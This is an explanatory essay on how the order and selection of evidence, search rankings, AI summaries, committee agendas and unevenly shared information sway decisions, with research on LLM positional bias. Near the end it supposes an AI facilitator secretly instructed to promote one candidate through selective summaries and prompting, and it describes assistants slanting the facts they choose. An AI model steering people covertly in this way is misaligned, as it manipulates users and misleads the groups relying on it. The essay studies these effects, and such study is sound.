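Reasoning well lets her draw the right conclusion from the evidence she receives, but she doesn't control what evidence that is. To improve her position, she has to change what the adviser can do or what he gains by it. She could ask for the full file, order a test of her own, or demand stronger evidence. If the judge insisted on being 90% sure, the prosecutor would have to design an investigation that wrongly pointed to guilt for only about three in every 100 defendants, down from 30.

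The judge would have to announce that standard beforehand and stick to it, even when she was tempted to convict a defendant who was 60% likely to be guilty. If she adopted it only after the prosecutor had run his original investigation, she would acquit all 100 defendants, including the 30 who were guilty.

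## The order in which evidence is seen

An adviser who shares all the evidence must still choose an order, and people who see the same evidence in different orders often reach different conclusions. The order would not matter to an ideal reasoner. If one finding multiplies the odds on a candidate by 1.5 and another divides them by 1.5, the odds end where they started in either order. Some experiments find primacy, where the earliest items count most, and others find recency, where the latest do. An adviser who wanted to exploit the effect would have to know which to expect.

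### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a model that can produce both. A person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it as evidence arrives:

new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − reference point).

When people judge whether a claim is true, each item of evidence has a value between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for), with 0 as the reference point. The weight of each item depends on how strongly the person already believes the claim. At full sensitivity to evidence, the weight equals the existing belief for an unfavourable item and 1 minus that belief for a favourable one. An unfavourable item therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and a favourable item raises it less. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call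 this a contrast or surprise effect.

Suppose a panel member's belief that an applicant can do the job starts at 0.5. She reads a good reference worth +0.5 and a poor work sample worth −0.5.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then poor | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Poor, then good | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

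The last item has the larger effect in both orders. The good reference raised belief in the candidate to 0.75, and the poor sample then lowered it by more than the reference had raised it, because an unfavourable item lowers a high belief more than a low one. With a favourable item of strength *a* and an unfavourable one of strength *b*, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by *a* × *b*, whatever the starting belief. Two items of strength 0.1 produce a difference of 0.01, while two of strength 0.9 produce a difference of 0.81.

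If both items are favourable, the order makes no difference. Each one closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to certainty. If one closes half and the other a fifth, two-fifths of the original distance is left in either order.

So far she has revised her belief after every item. If she gives only one judgment at the end, in the model she starts from the first item and makes a single adjustment for all the others, which favours the first item. She can do this only when the items are simple enough to hold in mind. Otherwise she has to revise as she goes, even if nobody asks her for a running score. In a long series, she also becomes less sensitive to each new item as she tires, which favours the early ones. The model makes the following predictions for a mixture of good and bad evidence.

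| Evidence | Judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |

A panel that scores an applicant after each document may reach the opposite verdict from one that scores him once at the end, even if both read the same short file in the same order. The person who designs the scoring form therefore also influences the decision.

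### How well recency holds up

The model's clearest prediction is recency when people revise their belief after every item and the evidence conflicts. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that found this effect. It was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the *a* × *b* rule implies, and it persisted after training designed partly to help people understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, who gather evidence in sequence and keep revising their view of a company's accounts.

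Most such experiments ask people to state a belief. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996) also tested decisions, using a naval radar simulator. In each of 50 trials, 40 students decided whether an approaching aircraft was friendly or hostile, and then learned whether they were right. Their two clues were whether the aircraft was on a commercial route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as commercial. Each clue on its own was correct 80% of the time. When the two conflicted, the aircraft was equally likely to be friendly or hostile.

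Half of the students always saw the route first and the other half always saw the radio reply first. When an aircraft was off the route but gave a friendly reply, students who saw the reply last were more likely to call it friendly. The opposite conflict showed a similar pattern, but that difference was not statistically significant. Each kind of conflict came up in only about eight of the 50 trials, so the evidence on decisions is limited. The evidence on beliefs is stronger. On a questionnaire after the trials, students who read the bad clue before the good one rated the aircraft clearly friendlier than students who read them in the reverse order. The order affected their ratings even though they had by then learned most of the underlying probabilities quite accurately.

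A minority of participants can produce an average recency effect. The economist Sarnoff found that order mattered for only a quarter to a third of participants, who overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed. On average, participants' beliefs were close to the statistically correct ones. Enke found a similar split in how people corrected for missing numbers.

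Recency may also have a simpler cause than changing weights. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* considers people who give too little weight to what they believed before. Evidence can be measured in points (log odds) that an ideal reasoner would just add up. If someone keeps only 80% of her running total whenever a new item arrives, a point for the applicant followed by a point against leaves her at 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the reverse order leaves her at +0.2. She would show recency even if all the evidence pointed the same way, as long as the items differed in strength. Two points and then one give 2.6, while one and then two give 2.8. The belief-adjustment model predicts no difference in that case, so experiments with consistent but unequal evidence could tell the two explanations apart.

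### When an early favourite changes the later evidence

In the belief-adjustment model, the poor work sample has a value of −0.5 wherever it appears, and only its weight depends on its position. J. Edward Russo and colleagues argued that the value changes too. Once people have a favourite, they read new evidence as more supportive of it than they otherwise would, which Russo calls information distortion.

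To measure this, his team gave people descriptions of two options, such as restaurants, one attribute at a time. After each attribute, participants rated how strongly it favoured one option over the other and said which was ahead. A comparison group rated the same attributes without a favourite. If the comparison group rates a menu 5 on a nine-point scale where higher numbers favour restaurant A, and people who already prefer A rate it 6, the distortion is one point.

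When a choice is close, a small bias toward whoever is ahead can decide it. Suppose a reference is worth two points to finalist A, a work sample is worth two points to finalist B, and a third document favours neither. A panel member gives whoever is ahead one extra point on each later document. If she reads the reference first, A leads by two. The work sample then cuts the lead by one instead of two, and the neutral document adds one, so A finishes two ahead. If she reads the work sample first, B finishes two ahead by the same steps. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), Russo, Carlson and Meloy used this mechanism to get people to choose an option that was worse according to their own earlier ratings. They did this by presenting the information in its favour first.

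The favourite can also come from a recommendation that arrives before the file, the first vote in a meeting, or a person's own early judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that influenced their final one.

This account predicts primacy in some of the situations where the belief-adjustment model predicts recency, and researchers disagree about which is normal. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* predicts primacy, quoting Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), who call it "among the most widely observed phenomena in basic and applied behavioral research". Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, offers a way to reconcile the two. He studied officers who operate the Patriot air-defence missile, working alone and in pairs on a simulator, and found support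 for the idea that they keep their early impression (primacy) if they can explain the latest information away, and are otherwise swayed more by that information (recency).

On that view, an ambiguous employment gap will probably do an applicant little harm if the panel reads about it after a glowing reference, but a forged certificate will ruin his chances whenever the panel sees it.

### Evidence in the order of a story

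The order of evidence can also persuade by making the evidence easier to understand. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build a story of what happened, rather than keeping a running total of guilt, and then choose the verdict that best fits the story. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), they tested this by giving 130 students the same evidence from a murder trial, with the prosecution's case first. Each side's evidence came either in story order, which followed the events as they happened, or in witness order, which jumped about in time as testimony does.

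| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Students who voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |

Story order helped a side a great deal, but only when the other side didn't use it. The gap between 78% and 31% is far larger than chance would explain, even with only about 32 students in each group. When both sides used the same order, the results were almost equal.

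This fits Brenner and colleagues' suggestion that people judge one-sided arguments by how coherent the material is. Primacy and recency don't explain it, because the prosecution spoke first and the defence last in all four groups. An adviser could write one finalist's summary as a career that led naturally to the post and the other's as a list of dates, without omitting or reordering any facts about who did what. A reader would have no obvious reason to object to either summary.

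### Search rankings

A search engine both orders the evidence and influences how much of it people see. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015) brought this to wide attention with five experiments on 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, then said how they would vote before and after looking for more information on a mock search engine. They could all open the same web pages, and the researchers varied only the ranking, which put pages favouring one candidate first, put pages favouring the other first, or mixed the two.

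In the first three experiments, people in San Diego considered an Australian election that they knew little about. A fourth used the same election with 2,100 people online, and the number who supported the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%. That percentage is a share of the candidate's earlier supporters, not of all voters. If 40 people in 100 supported her before the search and 55 did afterwards, the increase would be 37.5%. With real voters during India's 2014 election, the increase was a little over 10%.

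Few participants seemed to notice that the rankings were slanted. In the online experiment, 8.6% of those shown a slanted ranking showed awareness of the slant, and they moved toward the favoured candidate at least as much as the rest. In San Diego, the researchers also hid the slant by placing a page for the other candidate near the top, and in the last of those experiments nobody appeared to notice it. But the researchers inferred awareness from what people wrote when asked whether anything about the results had bothered them. Some people may have noticed the slant without being bothered by it or without mentioning it, so the true share was probably higher.

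The same team, joined by David Lazer and Christo Wilson, repeated the experiment two years later and found an increase of 39.0%, so the result is repeatable under those conditions. But the conditions favoured a large effect, because most participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, had one short session with one source, and gave their preference straight afterwards. A voter who hears about an election for months has many other sources, and the smaller effect in India is consistent with that.

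Order may not have caused the result at all. People mostly open the top few links, so those who saw a ranking slanted toward one candidate also read more pages in her favour. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Tim Draws and colleagues tried to separate the effect of order from the effect of what people read, using search results on debated topics. Participants saw a set of results that was balanced overall, but the rankings were slanted to different degrees. Their attitudes changed by similar amounts whatever the slant. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved toward the majority view among the results they examined. If that is right, a slanted ranking influences people mainly by affecting which results they read, and this depends on how far down the list they go.

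Following a ranking can also be sensible. A search engine normally puts more relevant pages higher, so a page's position is some evidence of its quality. When an experimenter shuffles the pages for other reasons without telling participants, position becomes uninformative.

### An AI summary above the search results

Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the links. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the separate effects of the summary and its position. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had the same mixture of twelve results for its topic, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral, in random order. About four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word summary, either at the top or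 in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from those results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

The researchers predicted that the summary would shift people's attitudes, intentions (for example, to drink raw milk) and policy views, and that it would shift all three more when it appeared at the top of the page. The table shows how far people moved toward the summary's stance, in points on six-point scales. A negative number means they moved away from it.

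| | Attitudes | Intentions | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit summary, compared with none | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Harm summary, compared with none | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Benefit summary at the top, compared with the middle | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Harm summary at the top, compared with the middle | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The predictions about having a summary held for all three outcomes, although only the harm summaries clearly affected intentions and policy views. The prediction about position held only for attitudes. This is weak evidence that position doesn't affect intentions, because the differences in intentions were not much smaller than those in attitudes, and each was uncertain by about 0.12 of a point. It is safer to conclude that position has a small effect, which this experiment was barely large enough to detect.

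The summary's position accounted for only part of its influence. About equal numbers of people saw the summary in each place, so the averages imply that a benefit summary moved attitudes by about 0.45 of a point when it appeared at the top and 0.30 when it appeared in the middle. A harm summary moved them by about 0.53 and 0.27. Every fact in the summary also appeared in the results below it, so the summary must have worked by selecting some of those facts, repeating them and putting them into fluent prose.

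As with search rankings, the effect of order is hard to separate from the effect of seeing less evidence, because a summary halfway down the page is easier to skip. Participants also saw the page as a fixed image with no links to follow, in a survey that typically took under five minutes. Someone with a real question about raw milk might read further, or might stop at the summary and never reach the results.

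### Product reviews, before and after their summary

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) controlled more closely when people saw each source. Its 278 participants considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read the seller's description from Amazon, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated their attitude to the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and they conflicted in half of the cases. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by editing Amazon's own text, for example changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", so that both versions covered the same features.

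Participants' attitudes moved about half a point more, on average, toward a summary's verdict when they saw the summary before the reviews.

| | Summary seen before the reviews | Summary seen after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Negative summary | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |

Summaries had more influence when they came first, mostly when they were negative. The belief-adjustment model suggests one reason. Participants who had read only the seller's description probably thought well of the product, so a negative summary could lower their opinion a lot, whereas many who had read the reviews already had a lower opinion. This can't be the whole explanation, because reviews that came first could also lower a high opinion, yet in an exploratory analysis, reviews moved ratings equally far whether they came before or after the summary.

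The participants rated each product step by step from a short, mixed set of evidence, conditions under which the belief-adjustment model predicts recency. The results for reviews read after a summary fit this prediction, with attitudes unchanged in 43% of cases when the reviews agreed with the summary but in only 23% when they conflicted with it. Summaries read after reviews left attitudes unchanged in 55% of cases when the two agreed and 46% when they conflicted, so people who had formed a view from reviews often kept it.

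Ignoring the summary at that point may be reasonable, because someone who has just read four detailed reviews expects to learn little from a paragraph about reviews. But Amazon presents its summaries as drawing on what customers in general say, which ought to outweigh the opinions of four customers.

Wang and colleagues report support for their prediction that final judgments would favor whichever source came first. That claim is too broad, because the reviews had no more influence when they came first. Their test also measured how far each source moved the rating when it appeared, not the final rating. Some of the summary's early influence may have disappeared once participants reached the reviews, although a shopper who stops after the summary would miss that correction.

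Participants also seemed to underrate the summaries. After each product, they ranked the description, summary and reviews by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5%. Some of the rankings in the 28% may still have been accurate, because a review that confirms what a shopper already thinks may be very helpful without changing her rating.

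### Order effects inside language models

The order of documents also affects the software that writes the summary. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than it did with no documents.

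Order can also affect language models when they compare options. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge which of two answers was better. By changing only which answer came first, they could make a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, beat ChatGPT's own answers on 66 of 80 questions. A hiring program that compares finalists two at a time could favour one of them only because of the alphabetical order of their names.

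David Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that models' summaries of long inputs also tended to cover the beginning and end faithfully and neglect the middle. All of these results come from models of 2023 and 2024. Later models handle long inputs much better, so the old percentages are a poor guide to current products. Anyone who relies on a particular system would have to test it by shuffling the documents and running it again.

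Where the effect persists, it can keep a fact from the reader entirely. Suppose the only mention of an applicant's dismissal is on page 20 of a 40-page file. A tired panel member who reads the whole file may give that page too little weight, but she has seen it. If the program gives the page too little weight and its half-page summary omits the dismissal, a panel member who relies on the summary can't recover that fact by rereading it in a different order.

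## How committees are influenced by agendas and unevenly shared information

The order in which people read evidence can change their beliefs. A committee's decision can depend on the order of its votes, even if its members have fixed preferences and always vote honestly. For example, they may appoint a different person depending on which two candidates they vote on first. Committees can also make mistakes when each member knows something the others don't, because members tend to keep discussing what everyone has already read.

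### The same preferences with three different winners

Suppose a hiring panel of three has three finalists and ranks them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | A |
| Member 3 | C | A | B |

Two of a committee's three members prefer finalist A to finalist B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The chair calls a vote between two of the finalists, then a second vote between the winner and the third.

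| First vote | Winner of the first vote | Opponent in the second vote | Appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | C | C |
| B or C | B | A | A |
| A or C | C | B | B |

The candidate who enters the voting last gets the job, so the chair can appoint anyone she likes by saving that person for the second vote. She can't choose a neutral order, because every order favours someone. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), a law review article by Michael Levine and Charles Plott, says more generally that the theory of group choice suggests that probably no method of combining votes, short of letting one person dictate, will reliably meet even minimal standards of consistency.

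The chair loses this power if one finalist would beat each of the others. If member 3 ranked the finalists C, B, A, then B would beat both A and C by two votes to one, and would get the job whatever order the chair chose for the votes.

### The flying club

Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft for its members. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members had strong and conflicting opinions. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Both men had preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda, so they designed a sequence of votes that would lead to a fleet they favoured, and the club chose one.

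People at a meeting cannot vote on a few hundred possible fleets two at a time, so they have to choose between groups of options. Such votes can eliminate an option that would have won any sequence of votes between pairs.

Suppose a panel of five is considering two specialists, A and C, and a generalist, B. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B would beat either specialist by three votes to two. The chair begins by asking whether the panel wants a specialist or a generalist. Four members rank a specialist first, and if they vote for a specialist, B is eliminated. A then beats C by three votes to two. The opening question sounds like a reasonable way to organise the meeting, and a member who answered it honestly might never learn that most of the panel preferred B to A.

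The plan fails if members vote to avoid their last choice, because those four members also rank a specialist last and would all vote for the generalist. Plott and Levine allowed for such differences by assigning a probability to each of several decision rules a voter might follow. In the example, if each of the four votes for her favourite's group with probability 0.8, the chair eliminates B 82% of the time. If the probability is 0.5, the chair succeeds only 31% of the time. In a large club with the same mix of preferences, the plan would almost certainly succeed in the first case and fail in the second, since individual differences tend to average out. The chair of a large meeting therefore needs to know only roughly how members tend to vote.

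A single successful meeting could have been luck, so Plott and Levine also ran laboratory experiments. They concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". They claimed only that setting the agenda could control a decision within a range of circumstances, and acknowledged that the limits of that range were still unknown.

### When members know what the chair is doing

Members who understand the agenda can vote strategically. In the panel of three, suppose the first vote is between A and B, and the winner faces C. Member 1 can see that A, her favourite, would lose to C, her last choice. If she votes for B instead, B wins both votes and she gets her second choice.

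But a chair who expects this can choose a different order. To get C appointed, she puts B against C first and saves A for the second vote. Everyone can see that A would beat B but lose to C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between A and C. Members 2 and 3 prefer C, so the chair again gets the result she wants.

*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) summarises earlier theory as finding that a person who sets the agenda has near-dictatorial influence when everyone votes sincerely, but considerably less when everyone votes strategically. That theory assumed one special type of agenda, which Congress and other bodies often don't use. The full range of agendas allowed by common parliamentary practice gives the agenda setter more influence, even over strategic voters.

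*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) finds that a chair can have even more power. In its model, the chair makes a series of proposals, adapting each to whatever the previous votes have left in place. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters are sophisticated and she can't make binding promises about later proposals. The result depends on a condition about preferences that holds, for example, when a group is dividing money.

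Suppose a chair and two colleagues must divide £100 by majority vote, and each colleague gets £50 if they agree on nothing. Suppose also that colleagues vote with the chair when they have nothing to lose by it. The chair can make two proposals. If the first fails, her second will give £50 to one colleague, £50 to herself and nothing to the other colleague. If everyone expects her to choose the older colleague, the younger one expects to end up with nothing, and so votes for a first proposal that gives the chair the full £100. Both colleagues understand what is happening, but neither can stop it alone.

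Real people might punish a chair who did this. Fischbacher and Schudy tested this in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020), using data from 225 people who voted in committees of three. Each committee voted on three proposals in turn and could pass any number of them. Each proposal gave a different member six points and took two points from each of the others. Purely selfish members would reject all three proposals and gain nothing, but if they helped one another by passing all three, each would gain two points.

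Members often traded votes without being able to talk or make agreements. A member whose proposal was still to come had a reason to support earlier ones, hoping for support in return. She lost that reason once her own proposal had passed, so going first was an advantage. In some committees a computer set the order of proposals at random, and in others a chair chose it. Most chairs chose the order selfishly and benefited from doing so, particularly when everyone could see how each member had voted.

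The other members knew that the chair had chosen the order and generally did not object. Members who benefited from the order supported the chair's proposal more often and those it disadvantaged supported it less often, but the difference was too small to deter chairs from favouring themselves. The stakes were small and partners changed every round, so colleagues in a real organisation might hold a grudge for longer, or they might be more reluctant to oppose the chair.

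### Hidden profiles

In these examples, members know which option they prefer and only have to vote. But many committees meet because their members know different things. In a hidden profile experiment, members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of experiment in 1985, and researchers have used it widely since.

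*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this task in which groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There are ten facts about each city, and a city's score is its number of good facts minus its number of bad ones. On all the facts, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member gets a brief with only some of the facts, and in all five briefs Myloria scores 3 while Eldoron scores only 1 or 2. All five members therefore arrive preferring Myloria, and a quick vote would choose it unanimously even though Eldoron is the better city.

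Groups spend much of their discussion on what everyone already knows, which limits how well talking can correct for unevenly shared information. This happens partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that every member knows has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) on a panel of three and an 83% chance on a panel of five. Adding members makes shared facts more likely to come up without changing the chance for a fact that only one person knows.

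Members also tend to share facts that support the option they already favour, according to research cited by Alsobay and colleagues. In a hidden profile, that option is the wrong one. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, cite further research showing that members discount information that goes against their initial preference and find information more persuasive when other members corroborate it. Nobody can corroborate a fact that only one person has seen, so a member who mentions one is asking her colleagues to take her word for it when they all agree on something else.

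Córdova and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission's finding that several American agencies each held clues to the 2001 attacks, but none put them together because their culture restricted sharing. An experiment with fictional cities reproduces the scattered information but not the agencies' secrecy rules and rivalry, which may have mattered more.

### Who writes the briefing

Whoever writes the document that committee members read before a meeting decides which facts they all know going in. Suppose a panel of three is choosing between A and B. Six facts favour A and four favour B, all equally important. A program writes a shared briefing with room for four facts, and each member separately learns two more, perhaps by calling a referee.

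If the briefing contains the four facts in B's favour and each of the three members privately learns two different strengths of A, everyone arrives counting four to two for B. If each privately known fact has a 30% chance of being mentioned, each member will hear, on average, 1.2 of the four strengths of A that she doesn't know. This brings her count to 3.2 for A against 4 for B, so B still leads. On average, A pulls ahead only if members mention more than half of what they privately know.

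Suppose the briefing contains four of A's strengths instead. The other six facts, two for A and four for B, are divided among the members. Nobody can have more than two facts for B, so everyone arrives preferring A. The two briefings are equally long and accurate, and with either one the panel as a whole holds all ten facts.

A reader may also treat a briefing as complete, which is the selection neglect described earlier. But the panel can choose badly even if every member knows that her colleagues hold other facts. She still has to learn those facts from them in the time available, and they have to believe the facts are worth mentioning.

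### Whether a second person catches the mistake

Skitka tested whether a colleague will notice what a person misses in the experiment with 144 students mentioned earlier, using the same simulated flight task and imperfect aid. Forty-eight students flew alone and the rest flew in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

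As noted earlier, a second crew member did not reduce omission errors. On average, participants in this experiment missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If one person misses events at that rate, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size, but it could have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.7 events out of six. The second person made no significant difference to commission errors either. In the published version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that teams and people working alone were equally prone to both kinds of error.

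The two students in a crew were not independent, because they shared a screen and an aid. When the aid gave no warning, both were reassured. Each could also assume that the other was watching. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A co-pilot who didn't also have to solve multiplication problems might have caught more, but real co-pilots have other work too.

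Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in two-person crews of professional pilots in a parallel NASA study. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and some learned that they must. Others learned about automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

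| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias to students reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. Neither telling students that they must check nor adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction made a reliable difference. Training may have failed to reduce omission errors because, when the aid is silent, students have no instruction to remind them of the warning or show them which gauge to check. Even after the explanation, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions within the same session.

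### Five votes or one

A majority vote can be more accurate than any of the people voting, but only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose five panel members each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837, or about 84%.

Now give the panel an adviser who is also right 70% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the members' own.

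| Members who copy the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 70% |

One member who copies the adviser does no harm, because she replaces one independent vote that is 70% accurate with another. When three members copy the adviser, they decide every case, and the other two members' votes have no effect.

The vote count is then misleading. If yes and no are equally likely in advance, a unanimous vote by five independent members is right 98.6% of the time. If they have all copied the adviser, every vote is unanimous and 70% are right. Someone who sees only "five to none" in the minutes can't tell whether the members judged independently or copied the adviser.

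A better adviser creates a conflict between what is best for each member and what is best for the panel. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time. A member who wants her own vote to be right should copy it, since that raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%. If all five members do this, the panel's accuracy falls from 84% to 80%. Having everyone copy the adviser improves on the panel's independent vote only if the adviser is right more than 84% of the time. The panel would do better still if it could combine the adviser's vote with its members' independent votes, but someone would have to record what each member thought before seeing the advice.

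Even without an adviser, real committee members rarely make fully independent errors, because they have read the same files and often have similar training. Their majority would therefore usually be right less than 84% of the time, and a shared adviser would lower its accuracy by less.

### AI facilitators that don't know the answer

A program can also help a committee without offering an opinion on the decision. Alsobay and colleagues tested whether a facilitator could get groups to pool what they knew, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose among the three cities. Some groups had no help, and some saw one message beforehand encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or the language model GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities, and both were told to make sure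 everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons.

| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose mentioned facts favoured the right city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the right city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

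Only the AI facilitator clearly increased the number of facts mentioned. It posted every 90 seconds, and 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, often someone who had been quiet, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the comparison provides little evidence about professional facilitators.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the bottom row could be due to chance. The eight-point gap between the AI facilitator and no help has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the AI could have made decisions somewhat worse or slightly better, but a large improvement is very unlikely.

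The last two rows suggest that many groups went wrong in how they weighed the facts. With the AI facilitator, 63% of groups mentioned facts that favoured Eldoron overall, but only 23% chose it. At least 40% therefore mentioned facts that favoured Eldoron and still chose another city. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that facts about Myloria, the early favourite, were nearly twice as strongly associated with the choice between the two cities as facts about Eldoron. Some members may have reasonably thought that transport mattered more than friendly residents, and the scoring doesn't allow for this. Even so, a facilitator that only gets people to share facts does not address how they weigh them.

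Córdova and colleagues had more success with an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all members saw the same four ratings, and each member saw two more that the others didn't. The groups talked for at least five minutes, and members earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate.

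Two-thirds of the groups had a facilitator based on the language model GPT-5, which again had no information about the candidates. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. After new messages, the model scored the likely usefulness of each action from 0 to 100 and intervened only if the best score was above 70. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

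| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private ratings of the best candidate mentioned, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Only the shared facilitator significantly increased the number of private ratings mentioned, and even then most of them never came up.

Much of the improvement may have come from groups agreeing more often. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for her counted as a failure. Their odds ratios for unanimity imply that 23 of the 46 groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, compared with 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one. Of these unanimous groups, 65% chose the best candidate without a facilitator, 70% with private facilitators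 and 68% with a shared one. The number that agreed on a wrong candidate also rose, from eight to 11 and 12 respectively. Agreement is useful when a panel has to act together, but counting majority votes might have shown a smaller gain in accuracy.

Differences between the tasks could also explain why the two experiments had different results. In the city task, all five members initially preferred the same wrong option. In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three started with the right answer and the group had to discuss the disagreement. The hiring facilitator also used a newer model and argued against early agreement, which the city facilitator wasn't instructed to do. Because the experiments differed in all these ways, they can't show which difference mattered. In both, the participants were strangers working on a problem with a single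 correct answer.

Neither experiment tested a facilitator that favoured an option. The methods a facilitator uses to help a group can also steer it. A facilitator that preferred B could call on the member who had praised B, leave A's strengths out of its summaries, and argue for an alternative only when the group was settling on A. Each of these messages would look like ordinary facilitation. Researchers could test the effect by giving some facilitators the candidates' ratings and a secret instruction to promote one candidate, then comparing how often groups chose that candidate with and without the instruction.

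## AI assistants that choose the arguments and facts a person sees

Before the hiring panel meets, one of its members may consult a chat assistant on her own. She uploads the finalists' files, writes that she is leaning toward A, and asks for help. Even if the assistant recommends nobody, its reply depends on what it selects. It retrieves only some passages, drops details when it condenses them, and raises some arguments but not others, perhaps because she mentioned her leaning. It may also tie the arguments to her job, age or values.

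The arguments and facts an assistant selects can favour whichever option the user leans toward (a user-following slant) or the same option for every user (a fixed slant).

### Retrieving sources and summarising them

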